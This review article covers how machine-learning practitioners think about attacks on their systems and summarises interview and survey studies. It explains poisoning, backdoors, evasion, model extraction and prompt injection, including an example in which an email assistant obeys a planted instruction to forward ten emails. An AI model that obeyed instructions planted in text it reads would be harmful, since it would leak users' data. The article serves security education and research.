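# Security mindset and threat modelling among machine-learning developers

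## What are a security mindset and a threat model?

A security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could deliberately make a system fail. A threat model is a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and what that attacker knows and can do. A person with a security mindset can write down a threat model, show it to colleagues and argue about it. Adversarial thinking, the skill of reasoning from an attacker's goals, knowledge and options, connects the two.

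These ideas all come from computer security. They also apply to machine learning, but a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so an attacker can target the data and inputs as well as the code. Machine-learning (ML) practitioners, meaning the people who build and maintain such systems at work, include data scientists and data engineers, and many of them never trained in security.

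### The habit of looking for the attack

In *The Security Mindset*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) illustrated the habit with a toy ant farm. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the manufacturer to post them to. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would "send a tube of live ants to anyone you tell them to." The friend was thinking about how the product worked, while Schneier had noticed that nothing tied the address on the card to the buyer.

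In his account, engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how to make them fail, which comes naturally to few people. He suspected that the mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography or software security, but held that anyone can practise it by looking at the world as an attacker would. The essay is one practitioner's observation and offers no data for either claim.

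In the comments on Schneier's essay, several engineers objected that good engineering has always studied failure. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, gave an answer that seems right: engineers mostly study unintelligent failure, such as a sideways load above the design limit or a flood that weakens the soil under a building, while security professionals study failure that an intelligent party causes on purpose. He added a point missing from the essay, that natural and freak events are often orders of magnitude more likely than malice, so the engineer's advice is often better. A third commenter, a programmer who also handled security at his own company, wrote that he could not build things and think about breaking them on the same day. This is only an anecdote, but any developer with both jobs might recognise the conflict of attention.

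In *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a minimal description of the mindset, and asked them what it consisted of. They sorted the answers into three connected activities: monitoring (watching for anything odd that might be relevant to security), investigating (looking for the flaw behind an oddity) and evaluating (judging whether the flaw matters in its wider context).

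Another of Schneier's examples fits this scheme. A student on a university security course collected her car from a dealership after a service, and the attendant asked only for her last name. Noticing this is monitoring. Working out how a stranger could use it to steal a car is investigating. Evaluating would mean asking whether the lax procedure makes sense for the dealership anyway, perhaps because its insurance would cover the loss.

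Schoenmakers and colleagues also found that the three activities develop in different ways. If so, there may be no single answer to whether the mindset is innate or teachable, since a course could make someone better at noticing oddities without improving their judgement of what matters. The interviewees mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they also described mental health pressures, tensions at work and damage to personal relationships. The study records how security professionals understand their own thinking. Its participants already believed that they had the mindset, and interviews cannot establish that they find more flaws than other people do.

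Other researchers use the term more loosely. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) use it to mean the habit of questioning software before trusting it. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people who use AI agents (language models that can act through tools such as email or files), uses it to mean a default scepticism. The study concludes that this scepticism, more than technical knowledge, set apart the users who resisted attacks. A sceptical user can decline to click, but developers must decide which defences to build, and for that they need to know what they are defending against.

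### Three questions about a spam filter

Cahalan's distinction between unintelligent and intelligent failure leads to three questions that developers can easily confuse: whether a system works on ordinary inputs, whether it fails by accident, and whether someone can make it fail.

Suppose developers build a spam filter using 100,000 correctly labelled emails. They train a model on 90,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000. It classifies 9,900 of those correctly, a test accuracy of 99 percent. This figure estimates how likely the filter is to be right about an ordinary message, meaning one drawn at random from the same stream as the test messages.

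Suppose the company using the filter opens an office in Lisbon. Almost all the Portuguese messages in the filter's training data were spam, so it begins to discard real invoices. The 99 percent figure was measured on messages from the old stream and did not cover the new mail. This failure is an accident. Developers can look for such accidents by testing on unusual inputs and watching the error rate after launch, and once they have fixed the problem, nobody will reword the invoices to get around the fix.

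A spammer will try to get past the filter. Suppose the filter adds up a score for each word and blocks any message that totals more than 5. An advertisement for counterfeit pills scores 7. The spammer adds six innocent words, such as "agenda" and "minutes", each of which scores −0.5, and the message now scores 4 and goes through. The test set contained few messages like it, if any, because nobody had a reason to write them before the filter existed.

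An attacker can also exploit the filter's errors. If it misses one spam message in a hundred, a spammer with a mailbox behind the same filter can send himself variants until one gets through, then send that variant to a million people. The 1 percent error rate was an average over messages that nobody had chosen for their effect on the filter, so it doesn't apply to the spammer's chosen variant.

A little notation makes the gap exact. Let *x* be a spam message from the ordinary stream and *f*(*x*) the filter's verdict on it. A test on spam estimates

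P[ *f*(*x*) = spam ].

Against a spammer, the quantity that matters is

P[ *f*(*x′*) = spam for every *x′* in *A*(*x*) ],

where *A*(*x*) is the set of all versions of the message, the original included, that the spammer is able to send and that would still sell the pills. The second probability can never exceed the first, and it can be close to zero when the first is 99 percent. No test set supplies *A*(*x*). Somebody has to decide what the attacker can do, and that decision is part of a threat model.

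### The parts of a threat model

A threat model has five parts. The asset is what is worth protecting. The attacker is the person or group who might harm it, and the goal is what the attacker wants to achieve. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the system, including its defences, and access is what the attacker can send, read or change. A single spam filter can need several threat models.

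| Part | A spammer | A rival company |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Users' inboxes | The model itself, and the money that went into it |
| Attacker | A sender of bulk advertising | A competitor with a paid account |
| Goal | To get advertisements delivered | To sell an equally good filter without the cost of building one |
| Knowledge | Whether his own test messages arrive | The public documentation and the score for each message |
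| Access | Can send any message, cannot touch the training data | Can submit messages in bulk and read the scores |

The rival and the spammer call for different defences. A cap of a few thousand messages per account would hinder the rival, who needs many answers, but would hardly affect the spammer, who needs a few dozen tries. A small change to the product can also alter a threat model, even if the classifier's code stays the same. If the developers retrain the filter each week on messages that users have marked "not spam", a spammer can influence the training data by opening a few hundred accounts and marking his own advertisements.

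Researchers have had particular trouble accounting for what an attacker knows. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes how early defences against manipulated inputs tried to transform the inputs, detect them, or retrain the model on examples of known attacks. These defences worked against known attacks but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Researchers then turned to certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, such as how much an input must change before the model's classification can change. The guarantee often reduces accuracy or requires a larger model. A claim that a model is "robust" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attacker, because a defence is easier to pass off as effective when it is tested only against attackers who don't know about it.

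Threat modelling is the activity of producing a threat model and choosing defences from it, and security teams have structured methods for doing so.

### Four attacks on machine-learning systems

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. The four attacks below differ most in the access they require.

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output, as the spammer did with his six extra words. The attacker only needs to be able to submit inputs. Mink and colleagues cite a case in which attackers got past the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and impersonated victims in financial systems.

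Poisoning means changing the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, either in general or only when a feature of the attacker's choosing appears (a backdoor). The attacker needs a way to influence the data, and a system that learns from the public provides one. According to Mink and colleagues, attackers did this to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, and made its detection system label harmless files as malicious.

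Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it. The rival company in the table would submit many thousands of messages, record the scores and train its own filter on them. Spammers could also use a copy to experiment without the owner noticing, since an input that fools one model often fools another.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's instructions. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing the sentence "forward the last ten emails to this address" and forward them. This can happen because the model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's email as the same kind of text, so the attacker only needs a way to get text to the model.

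In the background to their interview study, Mink and colleagues sort attacks into evasion, poisoning and "exploratory" attacks. Exploratory attacks include attempts to extract the model, recover training data or learn whether a particular record was in that data. The scheme does not include prompt injection, which is easier to attempt than many forms of the other three because anyone who can write an email can try it. A threat model for an AI agent therefore has to allow for many more possible attackers.

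### What interviews, questionnaires and audits can show

Most of the evidence on how developers think about these attacks comes from interviews, questionnaires and software audits, and each method misses something that another can detect.

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a prepared guide but follows up on whatever the participant brings up. This method is good at uncovering people's reasons and can show what they think of unprompted. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 ML practitioners recruited through Upwork, a platform for freelancers, and paid them $89 for 90 minutes. They first asked about each person's background and current project without hinting at security, to see whether anyone would raise it. They then asked about general security, followed by AML. They wanted to find out whether participants were unfamiliar with AML, so they defined it only after each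 participant had tried to explain it.

Such a study can show that an obstacle or a misunderstanding exists, but not how common it is, and Mink and colleagues state that measuring prevalence was not their aim. Freelancers who accept a paid interview are not a random sample. Even in a random sample, if none of 21 practitioners takes some precaution, the share who take it in the whole population could still be as high as about 13 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

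Questionnaires can reach more people with the same questions, so they can yield proportions and compare groups, though only for those who chose to reply. They also rely on people's descriptions of their own knowledge or conduct, and a respondent can tick an attack he had never thought about until he read its name. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which industrial software developers showed optimism bias when answering questions about secure coding. Their own classroom study has a similar weakness. Of 22 students in an exercise on judging add-ons for AI agents, 11 answered a survey both before and after it, and their confidence rose on all four items. The rise does not show whether their judgement improved, and the other 11 may have felt differently.

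A software audit examines what developers have produced, such as code, settings or published models, so it does not depend on what they say about themselves. It can show how often a flaw or a precaution occurs, but not whether a developer overlooked the flaw, accepted the risk or ran out of time. It also finds only what the auditor has decided to look for. For example, Wen and colleagues built three add-ons for their class. Each came with a harmless script, and the danger was in the plain-language instructions and settings around it. One add-on instructed the agent to write reminders into its own instruction file, where they could change its behaviour in later sessions. A reviewer who read only the scripts would have passed all three. The automatic scanner that the students ran flagged one problem in each add-on, but it could not determine whether the add-on was useful enough to justify the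 authority it carried.

Posts on developer forums, like code, record what people did without a researcher present, but the choice of forum can determine the result in advance. People who write about phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) on a security forum have already thought of the attacker, so their posts cannot show how many of their colleagues never have. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange*, a study from December 2025, nevertheless concludes from posts about phishing that developers are "already in the correct threat mindset".

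## What do machine-learning practitioners picture when asked about attacks?

When researchers ask ML practitioners about attacks, many picture a break-in involving a stolen key or a compromised server. Fewer picture a customer who sends the model carefully chosen inputs without breaking in. The evidence comes mainly from two interview studies, published in 2020 and 2022, that began this line of research. Researchers still build on them. For example, the 2020 study inspired the interviews in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026).

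### Twenty-eight organisations and eleven attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations. The researchers, all from Microsoft, interviewed a developer who built models and the person responsible for security at each organisation, although at some, one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. None were start-ups, and most were headquartered in the United States or Europe.

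Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of AML, though one would expect such organisations to be better prepared than most. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their ML systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently counting the three government organisations that gave no satisfactory answer as lacking tools. One security analyst worried mostly about malicious software and spearphishing (phishing aimed at a chosen person), and said that AML "looks futuristic." Six organisations were ready to assign staff to AML.

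The interviewers also went through eleven attacks and asked each organisation which one would affect it most. They took the attacks from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), which marks whether each attack requires unauthorised access in the traditional sense.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Requires unauthorised access? | Organisations choosing it |
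|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training data | No | 10 |
| Model extraction | Copies the model by querying it | No | 6 |
| Model inversion | Recovers private information behind the model through queries | No | 4 |
| Backdoored model | Supplies a model with a hidden trigger | Yes | 4 |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | No | 3 |
| Evasion | Alters an input to get the wrong output | No | 2 |
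| Evasion with physical objects | Wears special glasses, for example, to fool facial recognition | No | 0 |
| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a task its developers did not intend | No | 0 |
| Malicious provider | Recovers a customer's training data | Yes | 0 |
| Supply-chain attack | Compromises a model while someone downloads it | Yes | 0 |
| Software dependencies | Exploits ordinary flaws in the software under the model | Yes | 0 |

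The choices add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations had only one. The paper's breakdown of organisations by type also adds up to 29, so the team may have counted one organisation twice.

Poisoning was the most common choice, perhaps because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016 through the conversations it was learning from. A financial technology company mentioned Tay by name. Evasion, the attack that academic researchers had studied most, was chosen twice.

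Twenty-five of the 29 choices were attacks that need no break-in. This may not contradict the picture of practitioners who think mainly of intruders, because the interviewers had supplied the attacks, and people explaining their choices often named what they feared losing without saying how they would lose it. One bank wanted to protect the client and employee information in its models, and a large retailer worried that someone might "reverse engineer" its proprietary algorithm. Either could have had an intruder or a customer in mind.

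The zeros are also hard to interpret. Each organisation could name only one attack, so it could worry a good deal about its software libraries and still name poisoning. On the other hand, Siva Kumar and colleagues found many security analysts who assumed that the algorithms in popular ML toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch had already withstood attacks of this kind, which would give them little reason to rank the toolkit first.

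### Fifteen drawings of a pipeline

In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners to draw, to find out what they picture without being given a list of attacks. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works and where it can go wrong. An earlier version, *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021), sorted the same interviews under four headings, which the published version reduces to two main findings.

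The 15 participants all worked at European organisations with fewer than 200 employees. Several multinationals showed interest but withdrew after internal risk assessments. The published text dates the interviews to April and July 2019, which is probably a slip, because Bieringer and colleagues report that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to interview remotely, and they chose their attack examples using results that appeared in 2020. The interviews more likely took place in 2020 or 2021.

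Each participant described a current project, then drew its pipeline (the chain of steps from collecting data to running the trained model) on a shared digital whiteboard. The interviewers asked where security problems had arisen, what an attacker might want and what countermeasures the company had. Only at the end did they show descriptions of three attacks, which participants could add to the drawing in another colour if they thought them relevant:

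- For evasion, the example was a picture of a dog, altered slightly so that a model for telling cats from dogs answers "cat".
- For poisoning, it was a model that classifies every image containing a smiley as a cat.
- For membership inference, it was an attacker who measures the model's confidence in an input, since some models are more confident about data they saw in training.

The participants knew machine learning. They averaged 6.64 correct answers on an eight-question quiz about it, compared with the 2.66 expected from guessing, though Bieringer and colleagues admit that they don't know how reliable the quiz is. The participants knew less about the attacks. Most had heard of the common ones, but only one of the 14 who returned the questionnaire claimed to be "familiar" with any of them, which meant being able to write down the mathematics. Five of the 15 participants did not mention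 adversarial machine learning until the interviewers did.

### Model attacks and ordinary break-ins

When participants discussed attacks on a model, they often ended up describing attacks on the computer systems around it. One said that evasion would "require someone to exactly know how we deploy" and which keys the company used. Another thought that membership inference was possible "only if you break in". A third said that to poison the company's model "you would have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure". A fourth (P11) read the word "backdoor" in the description of poisoning and thought of Python modules (packages of ready-made code) that someone had tampered with.

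Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues had noticed a similar habit when they tried out their list of failures on Microsoft teams and 23 outside partners. Software developers and lawyers kept translating the failures into traditional attacks such as data exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data). The habit is therefore not limited to 15 people at small European companies, although neither team measured how common it is.

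The participants did, however, treat the two kinds of attack differently. Thirteen mentioned a defence, and all 13 named an ordinary one, such as encryption or passwords. Eight mentioned a measure that makes attacks on the model harder, but they had often adopted it for another reason. Three had people checking the model's work but did not think of this as a defence. Another company retrained its model on data the model was uncertain about, to improve accuracy. A team may well drop its manual check to save money if it doesn't know that the check also hinders poisoning.

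Participants also accepted ordinary threats as real but doubted those aimed at models. Seven of the 15 questioned whether real attackers had the motive or the ability, and four considered the problem someone else's responsibility. P9, whose company let users upload images, had seen few attempts to abuse the feature and concluded that poisoning was "not really a concern". But P10, who worked in a cybersecurity setting, had seen "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud" by exploiting gaps in AI systems. P10 added that these criminals had probably never heard of AML, and a developer who encountered such an attack could likewise classify it as fraud rather than AML.

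### When the mixing is a mistake

Bieringer and colleagues describe the mixing as confusion but leave open whether practitioners should treat the two kinds of attack differently. The answer depends mostly on the attacker's access. For example, the claim that membership inference requires a break-in is true if only employees can query the model and an outsider wants to know whether a certain patient's record was in the training data. But if customers can query the model, any customer can submit the record and look at the confidence score. The quotation doesn't show which kind of system the participant had in mind, and the researchers did not inspect the systems.

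The study's materials may have encouraged the confusion. Each attack description gave the stage under attack, the attacker's goal and an example, but none specified what the attacker could read, send or change. Participants had to fill in that part of the threat model themselves, and several assumed the attacker was an intruder.

That assumption is wrong for most of the attacks in the table. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues cite researchers who copied a credit-risk model on BigML, a commercial ML service, within ten minutes and with 1,150 queries. Stronger passwords would not have stopped them, because they used the service as any customer could. P9, who reported no training in security or AML, understood this and described how an outsider could submit 100,000 images and train a copy on the answers.

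P11's answer about Python modules is harder to call a mistake. Siva Kumar's team included software dependencies in the list of attacks on ML systems that it used in its interviews. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites work showing that attackers could exploit unpatched flaws in packages such as numpy and TensorFlow and damage the systems built on them. *Summoning Demons* (2017), a study of exploitable bugs in ML software, draws an even closer connection, explaining that an exploit aimed at the training phase poisons the model, while one aimed at the running model may allow evasion. It still distinguishes such bugs from the weaknesses of learning algorithms, which are the subject of AML, but someone defending a product has to deal with both.

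If P11 made a mistake, it was calling tampered modules "the only way" to install a backdoor, because outsiders who can influence the training data can also install one. Mixing conventional security with machine-learning security is sound when it leads developers to consider more ways an attacker could reach the model, but it is an error when it leads them to rule some out. A company may suffer the same loss whether a thief copies its model file or rebuilds the model from its answers, but encrypting the file prevents only the copying.

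A well-designed ordinary defence can still leave the model open to attack. P7, who worked in video surveillance, described a link that carried camera data out of a site and let nothing in from the internet. This protects the server well but doesn't block an attack by someone who walks past the camera in clothing designed to fool the model, because the camera is supposed to record whoever walks past.

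A later attempt shows how difficult it is to separate AI-specific security incidents from general ones. Bieringer and Grosse joined a larger group to design a reporting scheme for security incidents, partly to stop people from confusing the two. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI security incident as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in an AI system that leads to harm, such as injury or a violation of rights. The definition doesn't specify how the attacker got in. Read literally, it would cover a harmful leak of training data through a stolen password, the sort of case that was treated as ordinary security in the 2022 interviews.

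### The workflow around the model

The participants drew models as parts of larger projects, whereas most papers on adversarial machine learning study one model at a time. Eleven of the 15 presented their projects as a sequence of steps, six mentioned several uses of machine learning or several pipelines within one project, and five placed the pipeline inside a wider system. Twelve drew components that the researchers had not expected, such as databases, data capture or the environment in which the model runs.

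The interview guide partly explains why participants located security in a pipeline. The interviewers asked for a pipeline before they asked about threats, and then asked where in the pipeline the problems arose. Participants also included several chained models and the surrounding infrastructure without being asked, which is better evidence of how they saw their work.

Drawings of the whole workflow also represent a deployed system more accurately. When "the models are chained one after the other", as P14 put it, an attacker who fools the first model gains nothing if a later one corrects the error. Even a very robust model doesn't help if an attacker can change its answer in the company's database. A drawing of the whole workflow can also distinguish attackers with different access. P16 considered a competitor who might corrupt the labelled training data and a customer who might "ask a lot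 of questions to the API" (the interface through which other software queries the model). Measuring one model's robustness to altered images would not address either threat.

Some practitioners who took a wide view of the system struggled to describe specific threats or defences. When the interviewers asked P19 to specify a threat, P19 answered, "It's like everywhere. Internal threats, external threats." P18 at first said all the countermeasures were "in the API", and could describe them only after checking the documentation. Bieringer and colleagues concluded that a high-level view made it harder for at least some participants to assess threats.

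### Developers in 2026

Both sets of interviews took place before most companies had built anything on a language model, and participants mostly worked on systems with a training stage. A developer who connects somebody else's language model to an email account may have no training data. For that developer, the most important attack may be prompt injection, which is not among the eleven attacks in the 2020 study or the three that Bieringer and colleagues described to participants. Prompt injection needs no break-in, so a developer who pictures only intruders would miss it. These interviews cannot show whether developers of AI agents think this way.

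The old figures for know-how may also be out of date. In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a searchable collection of attacks on ML systems, because developers had nowhere to look them up. MITRE ATLAS now provides one, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The finding that five of 28 organisations had a working knowledge of AML is therefore a poor guess at today's proportion, and it was never an estimate for developers in general. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a follow-up survey, used questionnaires to quantify the interviews' tentative findings.

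The view of the whole workflow is probably less dated than the counts. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, concludes that these systems face the threats of ordinary software plus new ones from the model and its integration, so an assessment has to include the surrounding components.

Interviewers have also changed what they present to participants. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), interviewers let staff who monitor organisations for attacks name their own concerns before introducing five risks specific to language models. Two of the five were model drift, in which a model's performance worsens over time, and over-reliance on its answers. Neither requires an attacker, so someone who had learned to look for users who exploit a system, as well as intruders who break in, could still overlook both.

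## How common are awareness, concern and precautions?

Questionnaires can roughly estimate how common the interview findings are. In two surveys of ML practitioners, from 2020 and 2022, many respondents recognised attacks on models after reading a description, but few mentioned them unprompted. Very few respondents had clearly suffered such an attack, and the precautions respondents took came mostly from ordinary computer security. Two surveys from 2026 covered security staff instead, so they show little about developers.

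### Eighty-three volunteers in 2020

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed practitioners online between July and October 2020. They recruited unpaid participants through their institutes' websites and social media accounts and through ML groups on Reddit and LinkedIn. The link drew 1,471 clicks, but only 94 people finished the questionnaire, and 83 remained after the researchers excluded students. Some later papers give the sample as 72, which matches no group in the study. This may be a slip for 73, which was both the size of the pilot study and the number of employees among the 83.

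Many of the 83 participants did research. Asked where they applied machine learning, and allowed to choose more than one answer, 48 chose academic research, 39 industrial research and 38 industry. Sixty-four worked in Europe, and 49 had one to three years' experience. The mix matters for interpreting the paper's title, because someone whose model never leaves the laboratory has less to defend. The title comes from a participant who had never thought about securing the systems "mainly because they are research oriented rather than production oriented systems."

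Participants read descriptions of four attacks: poisoning, evasion, inversion (querying a model to learn about its training data) and impersonation (imitating a person's data record, for example to gain access in that person's name). For each attack, they could answer that they had implemented a defence, that they knew of the attack but had no defence, or that they did not know of it. Twenty-four percent had never heard of any of the four, while more than half had heard of attacks of this type. Between 10 and 20 percent said they had implemented a defence. The results section describes these people as having implemented an attack, but the question was about "solutions to prevent this type of attack", so the figure must refer to defences.

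Having heard of an attack is an easy standard to meet, especially when its name appears with an explanation. Bieringer's interviews from the same period had similar results.

Participants also answered questions about 14 protective measures. Up to half had implemented the familiar ones, such as access control, secure servers and removing suspicious records from the training data. Far fewer had used adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks. Most did not know privacy techniques such as differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one record. TensorFlow Privacy was the only one of eight software libraries for ML security and privacy that about half the participants knew, and few had used any of the eight.

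Most of the 64 participants in European Union member states reported that the General Data Protection Regulation had not changed their ML security practices. One described the change as having "checked some boxes in AWS" (Amazon's cloud service).

Boenisch and colleagues conclude that awareness was "relatively low", based partly on a score that combines participants' answers on the four attacks and nine of the measures. They rescaled the score so that the least aware participant got 0 and the most aware got 1, which put the median at 0.39. This scale only compares participants with one another. The raw scores ran from −1.55 to 2.21, and if the highest had been 1.5 instead, the same median participant would have scored 0.48. The 24 percent who knew none of the attacks and the small share with defences are better evidence of low awareness.

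The score is more useful for comparing groups. It rose with years of experience in machine learning (a correlation of 0.36) and was higher among people who built their own models or tools than among those who only applied existing libraries. It was not significantly related to academic degree or company size. Only 30 percent of participants had learned about ML security at university, while about three quarters had learned through practice and two thirds through self-study.

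Fifty-four participants (65 percent) rated securing their models as important or very important, but this rating was almost unrelated to their awareness score (correlation 0.07). The survey's introduction had described it as being about security, and Boenisch and colleagues suspect that some participants gave the answer they thought desirable.

### Twenty-four reported incidents

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. The researchers recruited first from their own contacts, then messaged members of online communities for ML practitioners. One community had formed around the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library for testing attacks and defences, so its members had probably already thought about security. Participants were unpaid, and their organisations were in at least 26 countries, mostly in the United States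 and Europe. Nearly a quarter of participants were ML engineers, and about a fifth each were researchers and data scientists. Up to 35 may have been academics without industrial experience.

The researchers began by asking participants for the most pressing security challenges in their AI work, before the questionnaire had described any attack. They counted 21 answers about adversarial machine learning, 35 about ordinary security, such as access control, and 52 about data, such as leaks or the difficulty of sharing it safely. Poisoning came up seven times, evasion three times and model extraction once.

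Twenty-four participants (17.3 percent) said they had experienced a circumvention. Their descriptions of the most severe case divide as follows:

- Five described an attack on a model, three of them evasion and two poisoning.
- Six described data breaches.
- Four described other conventional attacks, including criminals who used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine gave no description or one too vague to classify.

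The share with an AML incident is therefore 3.6 percent, and even that may be too high. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One poisoning case was only a vague mention of systems retrained to give false outputs. That leaves two fairly clear cases among 139 people. In one, users of a recruitment system spammed it to improve their chances in a job search. In the other, workers who already had access to training data because they labelled it feared that automation threatened their jobs, and stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

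Participants may also have missed attacks. In answer to a later question, one described users who tested different comments against the company's abuse and spam filters and told others what they had learned. This is preparation for evasion, but the participant mentioned it in connection with membership inference, and the count of three evasion cases does not include it.

About half of respondents (49.6 percent) rated the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2 percent rated it as high or very high.

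### Why participants dismissed an attack

The questionnaire then described attacks one at a time, without naming them, and asked how relevant each was to the participant's work and why. The table gives the number of written explanations for and against each attack's relevance, and the most common reasons for dismissing it.

| Attack | Explanations of why it is relevant | Explanations of why it is irrelevant | Most common reasons for irrelevance |
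|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 69 | 51 | Outsiders cannot reach the data (14); does not apply to this use (9); doubts about the attacker (8) |
| Evasion | 54 | 49 | Outsiders cannot reach the data (11); does not apply to this use (10); doubts about the attacker (7) |
| Membership inference | 45 | 45 | Does not apply to this use (10); data not sensitive (9); no argument given (4) |
| Model extraction | 45 | 40 | Does not apply to this use (13); outsiders cannot query the model (7); hard to do (4) |

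Participants rated poisoning the most relevant, as did the organisations in Siva Kumar's interviews. But all participants were shown poisoning first, and the researchers think tiredness may have lowered the later ratings.

Describing the threat also made a large difference. Only seven answers to the opening question mentioned poisoning, but 69 participants explained its relevance after reading a description of it. Some had presumably known about it already but had more urgent problems. Others may have been agreeing with the questionnaire. To check for this, the researchers included a made-up threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete an untrained model. It scored far below the real attacks, though some participants still reported high concern.

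Many of the reasons participants gave for dismissing an attack were sensible if true. One said that nobody outside the company could reach the training data because the company collected it in its own clinical studies. This is reasoning about access, which a threat model requires. Others said that their training data was public anyway, or that they replaced their models too often for a copy to be worth much. The researchers did not inspect the systems to check these claims. The sabotaged labels show how a company can overlook people who already have access.

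The answers on evasion look weaker. One participant relied on multifactor login, access roles, logging and encryption, which don't stop a customer from submitting a manipulated input. Five others defended the quality of their training data, but evasion doesn't alter that data. This may be partly because the questionnaire described evasion as "altering test data", which to an ML engineer usually means altering a stored file used to measure a model's accuracy. Someone who reads the phrase that way will naturally think of an intruder tampering with the file.

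Six participants thought evasion was relevant but did not regard it as a security problem. One suggested that it "may be a case of overfitting", in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Overfitting happens by accident, and fixing it will not necessarily stop an attacker.

### Training and perceived threat

Forty of the 139 participants had taken a lecture or an intense course in adversarial machine learning, and they rated all five real attacks as more relevant than the other 99 did. Their average ratings were 2.65 versus 1.73 for evasion, 2.35 versus 1.44 for model extraction and 2.88 versus 2.17 for poisoning. They did not rate the made-up threat significantly higher, which suggests that they were better at telling real threats from fake ones and not just more alarmed. General training in machine learning made a significant difference only for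 evasion and membership inference.

The size of the gap in concern between trained and untrained participants is uncertain, because the averages include people who gave no rating, and their missing ratings were apparently entered as a low score. If untrained participants more often failed to understand a description, part of the gap reflects comprehension instead of concern. The trained group also did not rate its overall risk of attack in the coming year significantly higher than the untrained group did. People who know about attacks seem to take each one more seriously when asked about it, without thinking an attack on them is more likely.

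*Machine Learning Security in Industry* acknowledges that causation could run either way. A course may make people worry, or people with exposed systems may look for a course. The worry and the course may also both come from working at a company that takes security seriously.

Trained participants also reported more precautions. Their organisations had an average of 3.45 out of seven kinds, including documentation, guidelines, human oversight, incident response and security testing, compared with 2.72 for the rest. The statistical support for this difference is unclear, since the paper's main text gives a *p*-value of 0.0024 and its appendix gives 0.05. The number of precautions also rose with past circumventions, expected risk and progress in putting models into production, but not with the number of employees. A written guideline counts as much as a security test in these totals, so they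 are a poor measure of how well a company protects its models.

### Where the 73 percent comes from

A much older and seemingly more dramatic figure for precautions comes from a survey by O'Reilly, a technology publisher. *AI development has major security, privacy and ethical blind spots* (Help Net Security, October 2019) reported that 73 percent of respondents did not check for security vulnerabilities while building models. The figure appears to come from *AI Adoption in the Enterprise* (Lorica and Nathan, 2019), a report O'Reilly published in February 2019. *Three surveys of AI adoption reveal key advice from more mature practices*, also by Lorica and Nathan, dates the survey to 2018, before both of the surveys above.

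Lorica and Nathan add that 81 percent of the respondents worked for organisations that already used AI. A later account by O'Reilly divides this figure into 54 percent whose organisations were evaluating AI and 27 percent whose organisations used it for analysis or production. A company still evaluating AI may have no model worth attacking and no reason yet to check one.

O'Reilly repeated the survey in December 2019 with 1,388 responses, and asked people to select all the risks they tried to control for when building and deploying models. If the 2018 question took the same form, the 73 percent are people who left one box unticked. Some of them may not have known what their colleagues checked, because about 26 percent of respondents to the repeat survey were executives. People in that survey most often controlled for unexpected outcomes or predictions, which can occur without an attacker.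 The 73 percent is reasonable evidence that security checks were uncommon in 2018, but a poor guide to what ML developers do now.

### Security staff in 2026

O'Reilly's September 2026 survey on AI covered 209 security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*. Forty-nine percent named data leaking through commercial AI tools as a main concern, and the same share named staff who trust unchecked AI output. Only 11 percent named prompt injection. About a quarter named AI-generated phishing, although 55 percent had encountered it in the past year. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly thinks phishing worries people less because training and filters have made it familiar. He considers the prompt injection figure too low and cites a study that found hidden text meant to trick AI systems in about 1 percent of résumés.

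These respondents protect organisations in which other people use AI. They have to worry about employees pasting contracts into a chatbot, which is hardly a problem for the engineer who trained the model. The 11 percent figure therefore cannot represent the views of ML developers. It may also understate how many security staff think prompt injection is dangerous, because someone can take a threat seriously and still have greater concerns.

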